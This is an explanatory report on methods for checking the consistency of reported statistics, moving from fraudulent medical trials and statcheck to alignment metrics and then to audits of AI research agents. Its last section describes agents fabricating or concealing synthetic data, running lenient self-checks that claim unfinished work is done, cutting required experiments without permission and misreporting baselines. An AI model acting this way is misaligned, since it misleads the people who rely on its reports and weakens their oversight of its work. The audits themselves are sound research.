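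These trials mattered because other researchers had already combined them with sounder ones. One widely cited meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies, had found that ivermectin cut deaths by about half. Its authors retracted it, and the benefit disappeared when they left out the trials that looked fraudulent or badly biased. In *The lesson of ivermectin*, Lawrence, Meyerowitz-Katz and colleagues (2021) argued that people who conduct meta-analyses should ask for individual patients' data instead of relying on published summaries alone.

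### Carlisle's trials, published and unpublished

Carlisle's baseline test also led to the correction of PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial which had found that a Mediterranean diet prevented heart attacks and strokes. It was one of the 5,087 published trials in Carlisle's 2017 survey, and its groups' baseline characteristics looked wrong for a randomised trial. The investigators checked their records and found mistakes but no fabrication. One researcher had assigned whole clinics to the same diet, and some participants had been given the same diet as another member of their household. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper in 2018 and published a corrected version, which reached a similar result but described it more cautiously.

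Carlisle's next study gives the clearest evidence of how much checkers miss when they have only the paper. Carlisle was an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, and assessed 526 randomised trials that researchers submitted to it between 2017 and 2020. For 153 of them the journal had a spreadsheet with the data for each patient. The results appear in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, where a "zombie" is a trial with so much false data that Carlisle thought it could not be trusted at all:

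| What Carlisle could examine | Trials | With false data | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper and individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| The paper alone | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The spreadsheets contained things that summary tables hide, such as blocks of numbers copied from one group of patients to another.

The gap between 44% and 2% probably exaggerates the benefit of having the data, because the journal requested data selectively. At first it asked when a paper looked suspicious, and later it asked for data with every trial from certain countries, so the 153 trials may have been worse than the rest. Carlisle also judged the trials alone, and nobody has independently established how many of his judgements were right. But selection seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference, and many of the 373 papers probably contained false data that nobody could see.

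### INSPECT-SR

Medical researchers have since tried to turn this experience into a standard procedure. A team led by Jack Wilkinson of the University of Manchester developed INSPECT-SR, a tool for people who write systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the trials on a question. It has 21 checks, few of them numerical tests like GRIM. Reviewers look for retractions and expressions of concern, for example, and ask whether the researchers registered the trial in advance and could plausibly have recruited so many patients in the time. They also look for copied text or figures and for results that contradict each other, then judge how worried to be about the trial as a whole.

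Cochrane, which publishes many of the most trusted reviews in medicine, now requires everyone who writes its reviews to use INSPECT-SR. Previously, only a few volunteers did integrity checks. Reviewers can now leave out an untrustworthy trial before any journal has retracted it. Most of them will still have only the published paper, so the requirement doesn't solve the problem that Carlisle found. INSPECT-SR's false-alarm rate is also hard to measure, because that would require a set of trials already known to be honest or false, and the truth about a suspicious trial seldom comes out.

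### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

Researchers can at least check statcheck's results by recalculating the p-values by hand, but those who have done so still disagree about how good it is.

The argument began in 2016, when a project ran statcheck on thousands of papers and posted the reports on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published research, often to allege fraud. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) describes one of these reports, on a paper that Schmidt co-wrote. Statcheck read 86 results in that paper and flagged 18, of which four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms, nearly all for the same reason.

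Schmidt's paper reported an experiment that measured the same people several times. The ordinary F-test can make results from such experiments look more significant than they are, so careful researchers apply the Huynh-Feldt correction, which reduces the degrees of freedom and usually raises the p-value. Many authors print the corrected p-value beside the original degrees of freedom, and Schmidt's paper did so, giving F(3, 21) = 6.47, p = .017. Statcheck did not account for the correction, so it recalculated the p-value as .003 and reported an error. It would have passed a paper that wrongly left the correction out. In a second paper by Schmidt, statcheck flagged one real error and raised 16 false alarms.

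Nuijten and colleagues knew the program could not handle statistical corrections but thought these were rare. The word "Bonferroni" appeared in only 0.3% of their articles, and "Huynh-Feldt" in 0.03%. Schmidt searched a personal collection of about 800 papers and found "Bonferroni" in 7.6%.

Nuijten's team replied with a second validation, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). They conceded that corrections were more common than they had estimated, but denied that corrections explained the high error rates in psychology. Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, reports that statcheck flagged 798 results in the articles Nuijten's team selected to study corrections, and that only 97 of these flags (12%) involved a correction. For one common correction, the Greenhouse-Geisser,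 the share was a third.

This is a good defence of the survey, but it doesn't answer Schmidt's complaint. An estimated error rate for the whole of psychology can still be useful despite some false alarms, but a researcher whose paper is named on a website associated with fraud may find that nearly all the flags on it are false.

The validation also compared statcheck with hand-checked results from 48 articles. Statcheck was 96.2% to 99.9% accurate, depending on the settings, and Nature's *‘Spell-Checker for Statistics’ Reduces Errors in the Psychology Literature* repeated the claim that it is right more than 95% of the time. Accepting every p-value would have been about as accurate, because about 95% of the results were correct to begin with.

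Two other figures are more informative. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of real errors that the program finds. Precision turns out to depend on what one calls an error. The human checkers had accepted p = .000, which statcheck flags, and corrected p-values printed with uncorrected degrees of freedom. Counting those 18 results as errors transforms the program's record:

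| How to count the 18 disputed results | Right flags | False alarms | Errors missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As correct | 29 | 19 | 5 | 60% |
| As errors | 47 | 1 | 5 | 98% |

So the two sides can agree on nearly every individual result and still describe the program as very reliable or not much better than a coin toss. The second row is fair if the purpose is to find numbers that don't match, but the first is fairer if the purpose is to find researchers' mistakes, because the researchers in the 11 cases with a correction had followed a common custom.

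Recall looks low under either definition of an error once the results that statcheck didn't detect, which the table leaves out, are counted. Statcheck detected only 685 of the 1,120 results in the sample. Schmidt assumed that errors were equally common in the other 435, which would mean about 22 more missed errors and a recall of 52%. The same calculation with the broader definition gives about 55%. Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, acknowledges that the program detects only about 60% of results and reports its accuracy for the ones it does detect.

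Switching on statcheck's allowance for one-sided tests cut its false alarms from 26 to 19, but it then missed five real errors among the results it read. With the allowance off, it missed none. The allowance also fails when an effect goes in the opposite direction from the one the researchers predicted. The correct one-sided p-value is then large, and statcheck will wrongly flag it, according to its manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*.

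Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested statcheck on 187 invented lines of text. It missed a result when a semicolon replaced a comma. It also mistook other statistics for chi-squared tests. When Böschen labelled results with each letter of the alphabet, in capitals and lower case, statcheck treated 43 of the 52 as chi-squared. Because the lines were invented, the test doesn't measure how often these mistakes happen in published papers. A related misreading had affected only 173 of the 258,105 results in the original survey.

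Language models may solve much of the reading problem. Pleunes had GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024, extract the test results from 40 articles and pass them to ordinary code for recalculation. The program found 805 of 869 results, and most of those it missed had no p-value to check. Of the 64 results it flagged as inconsistent, 53 were real errors, a precision of 83%. Counting p = .000 as an error raises that to 60, or 94%. The comparison slightly favors the new program, because Pleunes had dropped eight articles whose results were in tables missing from the web version.

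The same approach failed with GRIM. A test result usually appears in one line of text, but the sample size behind a mean may be pages away, and the model often could not determine whether a mean came from whole numbers.

### GRIM on unsuitable data

People also apply the GRIM test to data that may not be whole numbers. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* collects examples from PubPeer and journal debates, where commenters often assume that ages are whole years. In one study of a depression therapy, ten patients had an average of 56.47 on a symptom checklist scored in whole numbers, which is impossible because the average of ten whole numbers can't have more than one decimal place. The study also used a quality-of-life index, and GRIM would not apply to it if the researchers had weighted or averaged its parts. In that case, a commenter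 who tested both outcomes would have raised one valid objection and one invalid one that looked the same.

Nobody seems to know how many of the GRIM claims on PubPeer are wrong, and the commentary gives no count. It also includes a case in which the critics had reason to be suspicious. A trial of relaxation for cancer patients reported average self-esteem scores of 5.67 and 5.77 for groups of 40, which fail GRIM only if halves round up. The journal later retracted the paper because of wider concerns about its data and p-values.

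### Better research or tidier reporting?

Several publishers routinely use statcheck. PsychOpen, a publishing platform for psychology, has run it on every accepted research article since the start of 2017 and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication. This avoids most of the trouble that Schmidt described, because authors see the flags first and can explain the false ones.

Routine use of statcheck seems to reduce errors. In *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline in Statistical-Reporting Inconsistencies* (2024), Nuijten and Wicherts compared two psychology journals that had adopted the program with two similar ones that had not. Their preregistered analysis covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 test results from before and after the change. Inconsistencies, including gross ones, fell considerably faster in the journals that used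 statcheck. However, the journals had chosen for themselves whether to adopt it, and at least one of the two that did, *Psychological Science*, was also encouraging authors to share their data at around that time, which may account for some of the improvement.

A harder problem is that Nuijten and Wicherts measured the improvement with statcheck itself. An author who gets a flag can check the analysis to find which number is wrong, or can just change the p-value until the flag disappears. Statcheck would find no inconsistency in the published paper either way. Authors could even hide an inconsistency by moving the result into a table, which the program doesn't check.

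It is unclear whether consistent numbers are a sign of careful research in general. In 2011, Wicherts and colleagues found more reporting errors in papers whose authors would not share their data. But a larger replication, *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, found no robust evidence of this link.

More accurate reporting is useful because other researchers use the printed numbers in meta-analyses, where a wrong test statistic can distort the pooled result. But none of these studies shows that papers' findings became more likely to be true after journals adopted statcheck. Testing this would require repeating experiments from before and after the change and comparing how often the results held up.

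## Which of these checks can be applied to alignment experiments?

Many results in AI safety are counts that researchers report as percentages. A refusal rate is the number of prompts a model refused divided by the number it received. An attack success rate is the number of jailbreak attempts that worked divided by the number made, and a deception rate might be the share of transcripts an AI judge labelled deceptive. The numerator is always a whole number, so GRIM works on these percentages as it does on average ratings. Carlisle's test is little use here, because researchers usually give every model the same prompts and have no randomised groups to compare.

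### Testing a percentage

Suppose a paper reports a jailbreak success rate of 37.4% on 120 prompts, with one try at each. Since 44 successes would give 36.7% and 45 would give 37.5%, no whole number of successes gives 37.4%.

If the researchers tried each prompt ten times, they made 1,200 attempts, and 37.4% becomes possible because 449 successes give that figure. Repeated tries increase the divisor, as multiple questions do in a psychological scale. But if the researchers counted a prompt as broken when any of its ten tries worked, each prompt supplies a single yes or no, so the divisor is 120 and 37.4% is impossible again.

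Benchmarks built from templates cause similar confusion. A benchmark with 30 scenarios, each worded in five ways, gives a model 150 prompts to answer. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) counts the scenarios when deciding whether such a benchmark is large enough to use. A reader who took 30 as the sample size when checking a score averaged over 150 answers would raise false alarms.

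Some AI judges give ratings instead of labels. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates each conversation from 1 to 10. If the ratings are whole numbers, GRIM, GRIMMER, SPRITE and CLOSURE apply as they do to people's ratings.

### How many invented percentages would fail?

In the guide to the scrutiny package on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, Jung points out that percentages have two "free" decimal places. A rate of 37.4% is 0.374, so a percentage with one decimal place is as precise as a mean with three. GRIM therefore keeps some power until n, the number of yes/no results, reaches about 1,000.

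The exact power is easy to derive. There are 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0.0 to 100.0. With n results, the number of successes can be anything from 0 to n, which makes n + 1 possible counts. As long as n is below 1,000, neighbouring counts are more than 0.1 percentage points apart, so no two of them round to the same percentage. The share of percentages that are possible is therefore

(n + 1) / 1001

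If each invented percentage passes with this probability, six independent ones all pass with this probability raised to the sixth power:

| Number of results (n) | Chance that one invented percentage passes | Chance that six all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 1 in 57 million |
| 120 | 12% | 1 in 320,000 |
| 200 | 20% | 1 in 15,000 |
| 250 | 25% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 500 | 50% | 1 in 64 |
| 1,000 or more | 100% | Certain |

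With whole percentages the test loses all its power at about 100 results, and with two decimal places at about 10,000.

An example on RDocumentation, a site that hosts manuals for R packages, applies the test to six percentages from samples of 150. About 85% of one-decimal percentages are impossible at that sample size, and five of the six fail. The one that passes is 54.0%, which is 81 out of 150.

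The safety benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used have about 200 test examples on average. With 200 examples, a score can only change in steps of half a percentage point, so roughly four in five invented percentages would fail the test. To check whether safety training had damaged a model's other abilities, they also gave it 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. They report falls of 5.0 and 10.0 points on GSM8K and of 9.5 and 12.0 points on IFEval. All four pass the test because they are multiples of 0.5, which would happen only about once in 625 times with random one-decimal numbers.

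These probabilities assume that the invented values are independent and spread evenly. The scrutiny documentation makes the same assumption when it describes the percentage as "otherwise random". In practice, invented values may not fit this assumption. At n = 200, the possible percentages end in .0 or .5, so someone who favors round numbers could pass every time.

### Recomputing performance gap recovered

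Alignment papers often report scores that researchers calculate from other scores. One of these is performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* introduced to measure how well a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher. The experiment is an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. As *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes it, researchers measure three scores on the same test:

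1. The weak score belongs to a small model trained on correct answers.
2. The student score belongs to a large model trained on the small model's answers, mistakes included.
3. The ceiling score belongs to a large model trained on correct answers.

PGR is the share of the distance between the weak score and the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A student that is no better than its teacher gets a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. PGR was also the score that AI agents tried to raise in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues.

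A reader who has all three scores can recompute PGR, with an allowance for rounding. Suppose, for illustration, that a paper gives a student score of 0.80, a weak score of 0.62 and a ceiling of 0.84. Then PGR is 0.18/0.22, or 0.82. But the student's exact score could be anything from 0.795 to 0.805, and the other two have similar ranges. PGR is lowest when the student's score is at the bottom of its range and the other two are at the top:

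(0.795 − 0.625) / (0.845 − 0.625) = 0.77

It is highest in the opposite case:

(0.805 − 0.615) / (0.835 − 0.615) = 0.86

A printed PGR of 0.79 would be fine, while 0.90 would be inconsistent with the three scores.

This check becomes less precise as the weak score approaches the ceiling. With a weak score of 0.80, a student score of 0.82 and a ceiling of 0.84, the same calculation allows any PGR from 0.25 to 0.75. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes an experiment with an even smaller gap. The weak model scored 0.116 on GSM8K and the ceiling was 0.126, so a change of 0.001 in the student's score would move PGR by 0.1. On two other benchmarks in that experiment, the weak model beat the ceiling. PGR is not meaningful in that case, and the results table leaves it blank.

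Averages over several tasks can cause false alarms. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives the median PGR for 22 language tasks, and a reader cannot recompute that from the median scores. Three invented tasks show why:

| Task | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

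Someone who put the three median scores into the formula would get 0.10 and wrongly conclude that the median PGR of 0.50 was a mistake.

Chen and colleagues use a similar score with a perfect result, 1, as the ceiling. For each benchmark they calculate

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. They combine the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which for three values is the cube root of their product. If a method closed 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40 of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score would be 0.60, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.63. Under their rules, a method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero overall. A positive overall score beside a benchmark that got worse would therefore be inconsistent.

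### Could one set of counts produce all the scores?

Alignment researchers also build detectors, such as a monitor that reads transcripts and flags the deceptive ones. They usually report several scores for each detector. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of deceptive transcripts it flags, specificity is the share of honest transcripts it does not flag, and accuracy is the share of all transcripts it classifies correctly. All three are calculated from the same few counts, so they must be consistent with each other.

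For example, suppose a monitor is tested on 50 deceptive and 150 honest transcripts, with a reported sensitivity of 0.80, specificity of 0.90 and accuracy of 0.90. At that sensitivity it caught 40 deceptive transcripts, and at that specificity it cleared 135 honest ones. It therefore classified 175 of the 200 correctly, an accuracy of 0.875, so the three reported scores cannot all be correct.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) turns this reasoning into a general test. Once the numbers of positive and negative cases are known, only two counts can vary, namely the positives the detector got right and the negatives it got right. The program goes through the possible values of one count and works out which values of the other would give each reported score, allowing for rounding. If no pair of whole numbers fits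 every score, the reported scores are inconsistent. The method covers 20 common scores and can handle test sets with millions of cases.

The program is a free Python package. In *mlscorecheck*, Kovács and Fazekas (2023) demonstrate it on a test set with 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. If a detector gets 81 of the positives and 850 of the negatives right, its accuracy is 0.8464. The program accepts this figure along with the matching sensitivity and F1 score (a combination of precision and recall). If the user changes the accuracy to 0.8474, or enters 110 positives instead of 100, no pair of counts for correctly classified positives and negatives fits the scores.

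A rougher version needs no sample size. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it can't be higher than both or lower than both. The weights are the shares of positive and negative cases, which means that a reader can also work backwards:

share of positives = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity)

For the invented monitor with its correct accuracy of 0.875, this gives a deceptive share of 0.025/0.10, or 25%, which matches 50 deceptive transcripts out of 200. If the paper had described a test set that was half deceptive, that description would be inconsistent with the reported figures.

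Averaged scores are harder to check. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide their data into five parts and test on each part after training on the other four. They can then average the five scores or pool the counts and calculate each score once. The results often differ slightly, and Fazekas and Kovács note that researchers often don't state which method they used. A checker can try both. Pooled scores can be checked like scores from a single test set, but averaged scores have far too many possible combinations to try one by one, so the program uses integer programming, which finds whole numbers that satisfy a set of conditions. This works for only four scores: accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the average of the last two.

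### What the test found in published papers

Fazekas and Kovács have used these methods mainly on medical papers. In one case, several teams had reported almost perfect predictions of premature birth from electrical recordings of the womb. The dataset contained only 38 premature births among 300 records. To help their programs learn, the teams had created artificial examples of premature births, which is acceptable in the training data but not in the test data. Another group had rebuilt the methods from 11 papers and concluded that the artificial examples had probably leaked into the test data.

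There are signs of the same mistake in the printed scores alone. One of the papers reported a sensitivity of 0.9139, a specificity of 0.9733 and an accuracy of 0.9447. With 38 positives and 262 negatives, the accuracy should be the weighted average of the first two, about 0.966. The paper also mentioned using artificial examples to raise the number of positives to 244, which makes the weighted average 0.9447, the same as the printed accuracy. Because the scores were averages over five folds, Fazekas and Kovács checked all 918 ways of dividing the original records and found that none could produce the printed scores. They then found a division of the enlarged dataset that could.

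They also examined 100 papers on software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The photographs are round images on a dark background, which makes up about 30% of the pixels. Any program can tell that the background contains no vessels, so including it raises the accuracy. About 30% of the scores didn't fit a calculation with the background or one without it. The rest fitted one of the two, and most of the papers ranked programs by comparing scores that included the background with scores that didn't. A jailbreak detector's accuracy would be inflated in the same way if its developers added many obviously harmless prompts to the test.

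The results were more mixed for skin cancer detection. Of ten highly cited papers, three were unsuitable for testing and two had no inconsistencies. Three others had a few inconsistencies, which may have been typing errors. The last two reported scores that did not fit the experiments described, but one of them used an unusual weighting that made sensitivity equal to accuracy. Its scores were consistent once Fazekas and Kovács allowed for the weighting.

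That case matters because they describe the test as having no false positives. A failure proves that something is wrong, but the error may be in the checker's assumption about how the authors calculated the scores.

### Where the checks fail

GRIM cannot test scores on large benchmarks. The full test set of MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, has 14,042 questions, so every two-decimal percentage is possible. Chen and colleagues used a random sample of 300 questions, for which about 70% of one-decimal percentages are impossible. A checker who assumed they had used the full benchmark would miss the chance to test their scores.

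Printed margins of error can help with large benchmarks, for the same reason that DEBIT works in large samples: the spread of yes/no data follows from the rate. If p is the success rate, written as a fraction, its standard error is

SE = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

The standard error (SE) of a success rate p over n independent tries is √(p × (1 − p) / n), which is 4.4 percentage points for 45 successes in 120 tries. Rearranging the formula gives n = p × (1 − p) / SE², so a reader can estimate the sample size when a paper omits it. A rate of 37.5% with a standard error of 4.4 points implies between 119 and 123 results. This fails if the reported margin of error describes something other than this standard error, such as the variation between training runs with different seeds. It also fails if the researchers tried each prompt several times, because tries at the same prompt tend to have similar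 results. If a paper gives neither the sample size nor a margin of error, a reader cannot use GRIM.

Weighted averages can make a correct percentage look impossible. Suppose the jailbreak in the first illustration worked on 16 of 50 prompts about weapons (32.0%) and 30 of 70 about fraud (42.9%). Weighting the two categories equally gives an average of 37.4%, while the overall rate is 46 out of 120, or 38.3%. Both are legitimate summaries, but the average would fail GRIM if reported without explanation.

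Undisclosed exclusions have the same effect. If five of the 120 prompts had crashed and the jailbreak had worked on 43 of the other 115, the rate would again be 37.4%. No other total from 110 to 119 can give that rate, so a checker could at least ask the authors whether they had dropped five prompts.

*Theoria*, a study of a system that verifies AI models' reasoning, shows how to avoid the problem. The researchers selected 200 exam problems, but nine runs crashed and content filters blocked another six. The system certified answers to 105 of the remaining 185, or 56.76%. No whole number of problems out of 200 gives that percentage, but *Theoria* (2026) reports both totals and explains the difference. Safety evaluations may often lose prompts this way, because content filters are meant to block harmful requests.

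Totals can be hard to interpret even in a detailed paper. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by their agents, or 2.4%. Ten charts in the same paper count the methods that the agents proposed for each alignment failure, and these counts add up to 1,660. The two totals may cover different things, but using the second would lower the cheating rate to 2.3%. Chen and colleagues also sort the 39 cases into three types, with 26, 10 and 8 cases, which add up to 44, presumably because some cases belong to more than one type. A checker who expected the three types' percentages to add up to 100 would raise a false alarm.

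GRIM does not apply to continuous measurements. Some alignment researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of, for example, deception. A probe's average output can take any value, like an average height. If the researchers set a threshold and count the transcripts above it, they have yes/no data again, and the checks on percentages and detector scores apply.

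### What an author must report

Kovács and Fazekas's program needs the scores, how they were rounded, and a description of the experiment. The description is where papers most often fall short. For alignment experiments, it should include the following:

| Result | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|
| Refusal or attack success rate | The count itself, such as 45/120; the number of tries per prompt and how they were combined; any prompts left out, with reasons |
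| Average over categories or benchmarks | The size and score of each one, and the weights |
| Detector scores | The numbers of positive and negative cases; for cross-validation, the contents of each fold and whether the authors averaged scores or pooled counts |
| Performance gap recovered | The weak, student and ceiling scores for each task |
| Ratings by an AI judge | The scale, the number of ratings, whether they are whole numbers, and the standard deviation |
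| Margin of error | What it measures, such as variation between prompts or between training runs |

Reporting scores to an extra decimal place also makes the check more sensitive. If the three scores in the PGR illustration were reported as 0.800, 0.620 and 0.840, the possible range would shrink from 0.77–0.86 to 0.81–0.82, and the check would catch a misprinted PGR of 0.85.

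## How do AI research agents misreport their results?

An early figure that is still often quoted comes from MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which AI agents proposed, carried out and wrote up their own machine-learning research. According to Lee and colleagues, about 80% of its coding agents' tasks ended in fabricated or invalidated results. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, describe a common way this happens. When the code fails, the agent generates placeholder data and reports the findings as if the analysis had worked.

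"Fabricated or invalidated" covers a lot of ground. Three audits from 2026 make it easier to see what actually goes wrong.

Lee and colleagues published a study in October with 15 research problems. Most of the problems came from scientists at US national laboratories, who proposed follow-ups to their own papers and reviewed the grading criteria. The agents could read those criteria in advance. They had no time limit and could return to their work for up to five rounds.

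*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited a research system that works without human help. The company Analemma ran the system for 417 hours, during which it wrote 166 papers on AI for about $1,120 each. Thirteen of the papers were on AI safety and alignment. Volunteers with access to the code, logs and raw results behind each paper then wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers, looking for eight kinds of integrity problem.

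Yang and colleagues tested what agents do when they cannot complete a task honestly. They gave seven models 33 tasks, each with a trap, such as a request to analyse a data file that contained no data. The agent was supposed to admit the problem. They graded all 231 runs by hand, using checklists they had written beforehand.

### Papers that contradict the code and logs

The most common integrity violation in Lee and colleagues' audit was a mismatch between the paper and the code or the agreed procedure, which affected 90 of the 135 submissions. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. Many submissions had both problems.

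A mismatch between a paper and its code can be trivial, such as a wrong number of training epochs (passes through the training data), in which case the results may still be sound. It is serious when the paper describes one model and the code runs another, because the results then belong to a different experiment. Reviewers of the FARS papers described nonexistent or misdescribed methods and baselines in 22 of the 282 reviews (7.8%) and contradictory numbers in 37 (13.1%), often because the abstract and the tables gave different figures for the same quantity. Tang and colleagues note that agents sometimes mix values from different runs without disclosing it. Tracing individual numbers suggests that most unsupported ones are misattributed, not invented.

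Contradictory numbers can be an honest mistake. Lee and colleagues' own paper reports results for 135 submissions, but some passages refer to 105. In one of those passages, GPT-5.6-Sol is the only agent with submissions that passed the integrity criteria, but the results table lists three such agents. Seven agents would have produced 105 submissions, so the most likely explanation is that the researchers added two agents late and didn't update all of the text. An agent that made the same mistake could have failed their audit.

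### Claims of work that never happened

In 68 of the 135 submissions, the agent claimed to have done work that it hadn't. An agent can do this without telling an obvious lie, as one of Lee and colleagues' examples shows.

Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, planned to test four families of a mathematical function at two settings each, but its program for launching the experiments included those families at only one setting. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, and gave that program the launcher's list of experiments instead of the original plan. The check showed "41/41" complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on that result in later reviews of its work.

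Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checking of this kind in 58. In 21, the agent had cut back the required work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments. Giving agents more time doesn't seem to help, since among projects by the same agent, those that ran longer passed no more of the integrity criteria.

Agents also invent steps to fill gaps in their sources. Yang and colleagues asked the models to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a procedure for making copper nanoparticles. Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 Pro added a centrifuge speed of 4,000 rpm and other details that weren't in the notebook, and attributed them to a "literature correlation" step. A reader would take this for a record of where the numbers came from. The agent also made up the solvent for stopping the reaction, so somebody who followed the procedure could have an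 accident.

Poor records make false claims harder to catch. Lee and colleagues found inadequate files or records in 128 of the 135 submissions. Missing items included training logs for each random seed and a timestamped plan written before the tests.

### Invented data

Agents rarely made up results outright in Lee and colleagues' audit. Only two submissions, one by Kimi-K3 and one by GLM-5.3, contained hard-coded results, meaning numbers that the agent typed into the program and presented as its output. Both models are Chinese and have downloadable weights.

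Reviewers of the FARS papers described fabricated results more often, in 21 of the 282 reviews (7.4%). But Tang and colleagues defined this category broadly, to include numbers that contradict the logs, numbers reviewers could not trace to any file, and results from a more favourable configuration than the one in the paper. Some of these would count as misattribution or selective reporting under a narrower definition. FARS checks its numbers against the result files before finishing a paper, so these are the problems its own check missed.

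Models invent results much more often when the data don't exist. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the models had to analyse readings from industrial machines, but the file contained only column headings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows. It gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that were not in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

To find out why agents do this, Yang and colleagues repeated the three missing-data tasks with two versions of the instructions. One version told the agent never to stop, ask questions or give up because of missing data. The other left those orders out. Each of the seven models did each task three times with each version, which made 63 runs per version:

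| What the agent did | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57%) | 35 of 63 (56%) |
| Generated it and didn't disclose it | 13 of 63 (21%) | 2 of 63 (3%) |

The pressure made almost no difference to whether agents generated data, but it made them much less likely to admit it. People who run research agents can therefore easily reduce concealment by not forbidding the agents to report failure, though the agents will probably still generate data to fill gaps.

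The 63 runs are repeats of only 21 combinations of model and task. Ten of the 13 concealed cases came from the empty machine file, and Kimi produced the other three. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that all seven models generated synthetic data when data were missing, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did not do so in any of its 18 repeated runs.

Even disclosing a problem may not help the reader much. Yang and colleagues found that agents often mentioned a problem in a limitations section but left the main findings, tables and recommendations unchanged.

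### Unfair comparisons and selected runs

A paper can mislead even when it matches its logs. FARS reviewers mentioned flawed experimental design more than any other problem, in 64 of the 282 reviews (22.7%). Tang and colleagues use this term for designs that bias the result, such as testing on questions that leaked into the training data or giving the new method more computing power than the old one. The term also covers cases where the agent hand-picked seeds or left out unfavourable runs.

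Lee and colleagues found similar problems. In 23 submissions, the agent developed its method using held-out data, which it should have saved for the final test. Another 21 contained misleading comparisons or conclusions, and 15 misreported the results of the baseline, the existing method that the new one had to beat. The models with downloadable weights wrote 12 of those 15.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found no misuse of test data in 21 runs designed to tempt agents into it, and no cherry-picking of metrics in another 21. Models have probably learned the textbook rules against both well enough to follow them in a short task with clearly labelled files. Lee and colleagues' agents worked for hours and made many more decisions, any of which could involve the wrong file.

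Undisclosed selection of the best run is especially hard to count, because a checker would need the records of all the other runs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined what the developers of 24 automated research systems had released. It found code for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. For most of these systems, an outsider can't tell how many times the agent ran the code before getting the published result.

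### What the percentages count

These audits produce very different headline figures, partly because they count different things:

| Source | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench | Tasks with fabricated or invalidated results | About 80% |
| Lee and colleagues | Papers that failed at least one integrity criterion | 84% (114 of 135) |
| Lee and colleagues | Papers that failed more than a tenth of the criteria | 77% (104 of 135) |
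| Tang and colleagues | Papers for which at least one reviewer recorded a violation | 28% (39 of 140) |
| Tang and colleagues | Reviews that described any integrity problem | 44% (124 of 282) |
| Yang and colleagues | Runs with misconduct, on tasks designed to provoke it | 16% (36 of 231) |
| Yang and colleagues | Runs with misconduct or poor methods, on the same tasks | 34% (79 of 231) |

The 84% figure depends less on strict grading than one might expect. Allowing each paper to fail up to a tenth of the criteria would let only ten more papers pass. Most of the failing papers had several problems.

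The definition of a violation matters more. Tang and colleagues told their reviewers to record a violation only for deception or for claims that the files contradicted, and to treat rounding differences and garbled author names as minor. This is probably one reason their rate is a third of Lee and colleagues'. The projects also differed. FARS chose its own topics and wrote short papers with one main claim, while Lee and colleagues' agents had to meet a scientist's detailed requirements and so had more opportunities to fall short.

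More than half of the runs in Yang and colleagues' 34% involved only incomplete or badly done analysis, with no misconduct, so the figure is not a rate of dishonesty. The 16% doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary research either, because every task contained a trap.

None of these figures measures how often agents invent results. The evidence suggests that they do so far less often than the headline figures imply, at least when they have real data. But half of Lee and colleagues' submissions contained a false claim of completed work, which can mislead a reader just as badly as an invented result.

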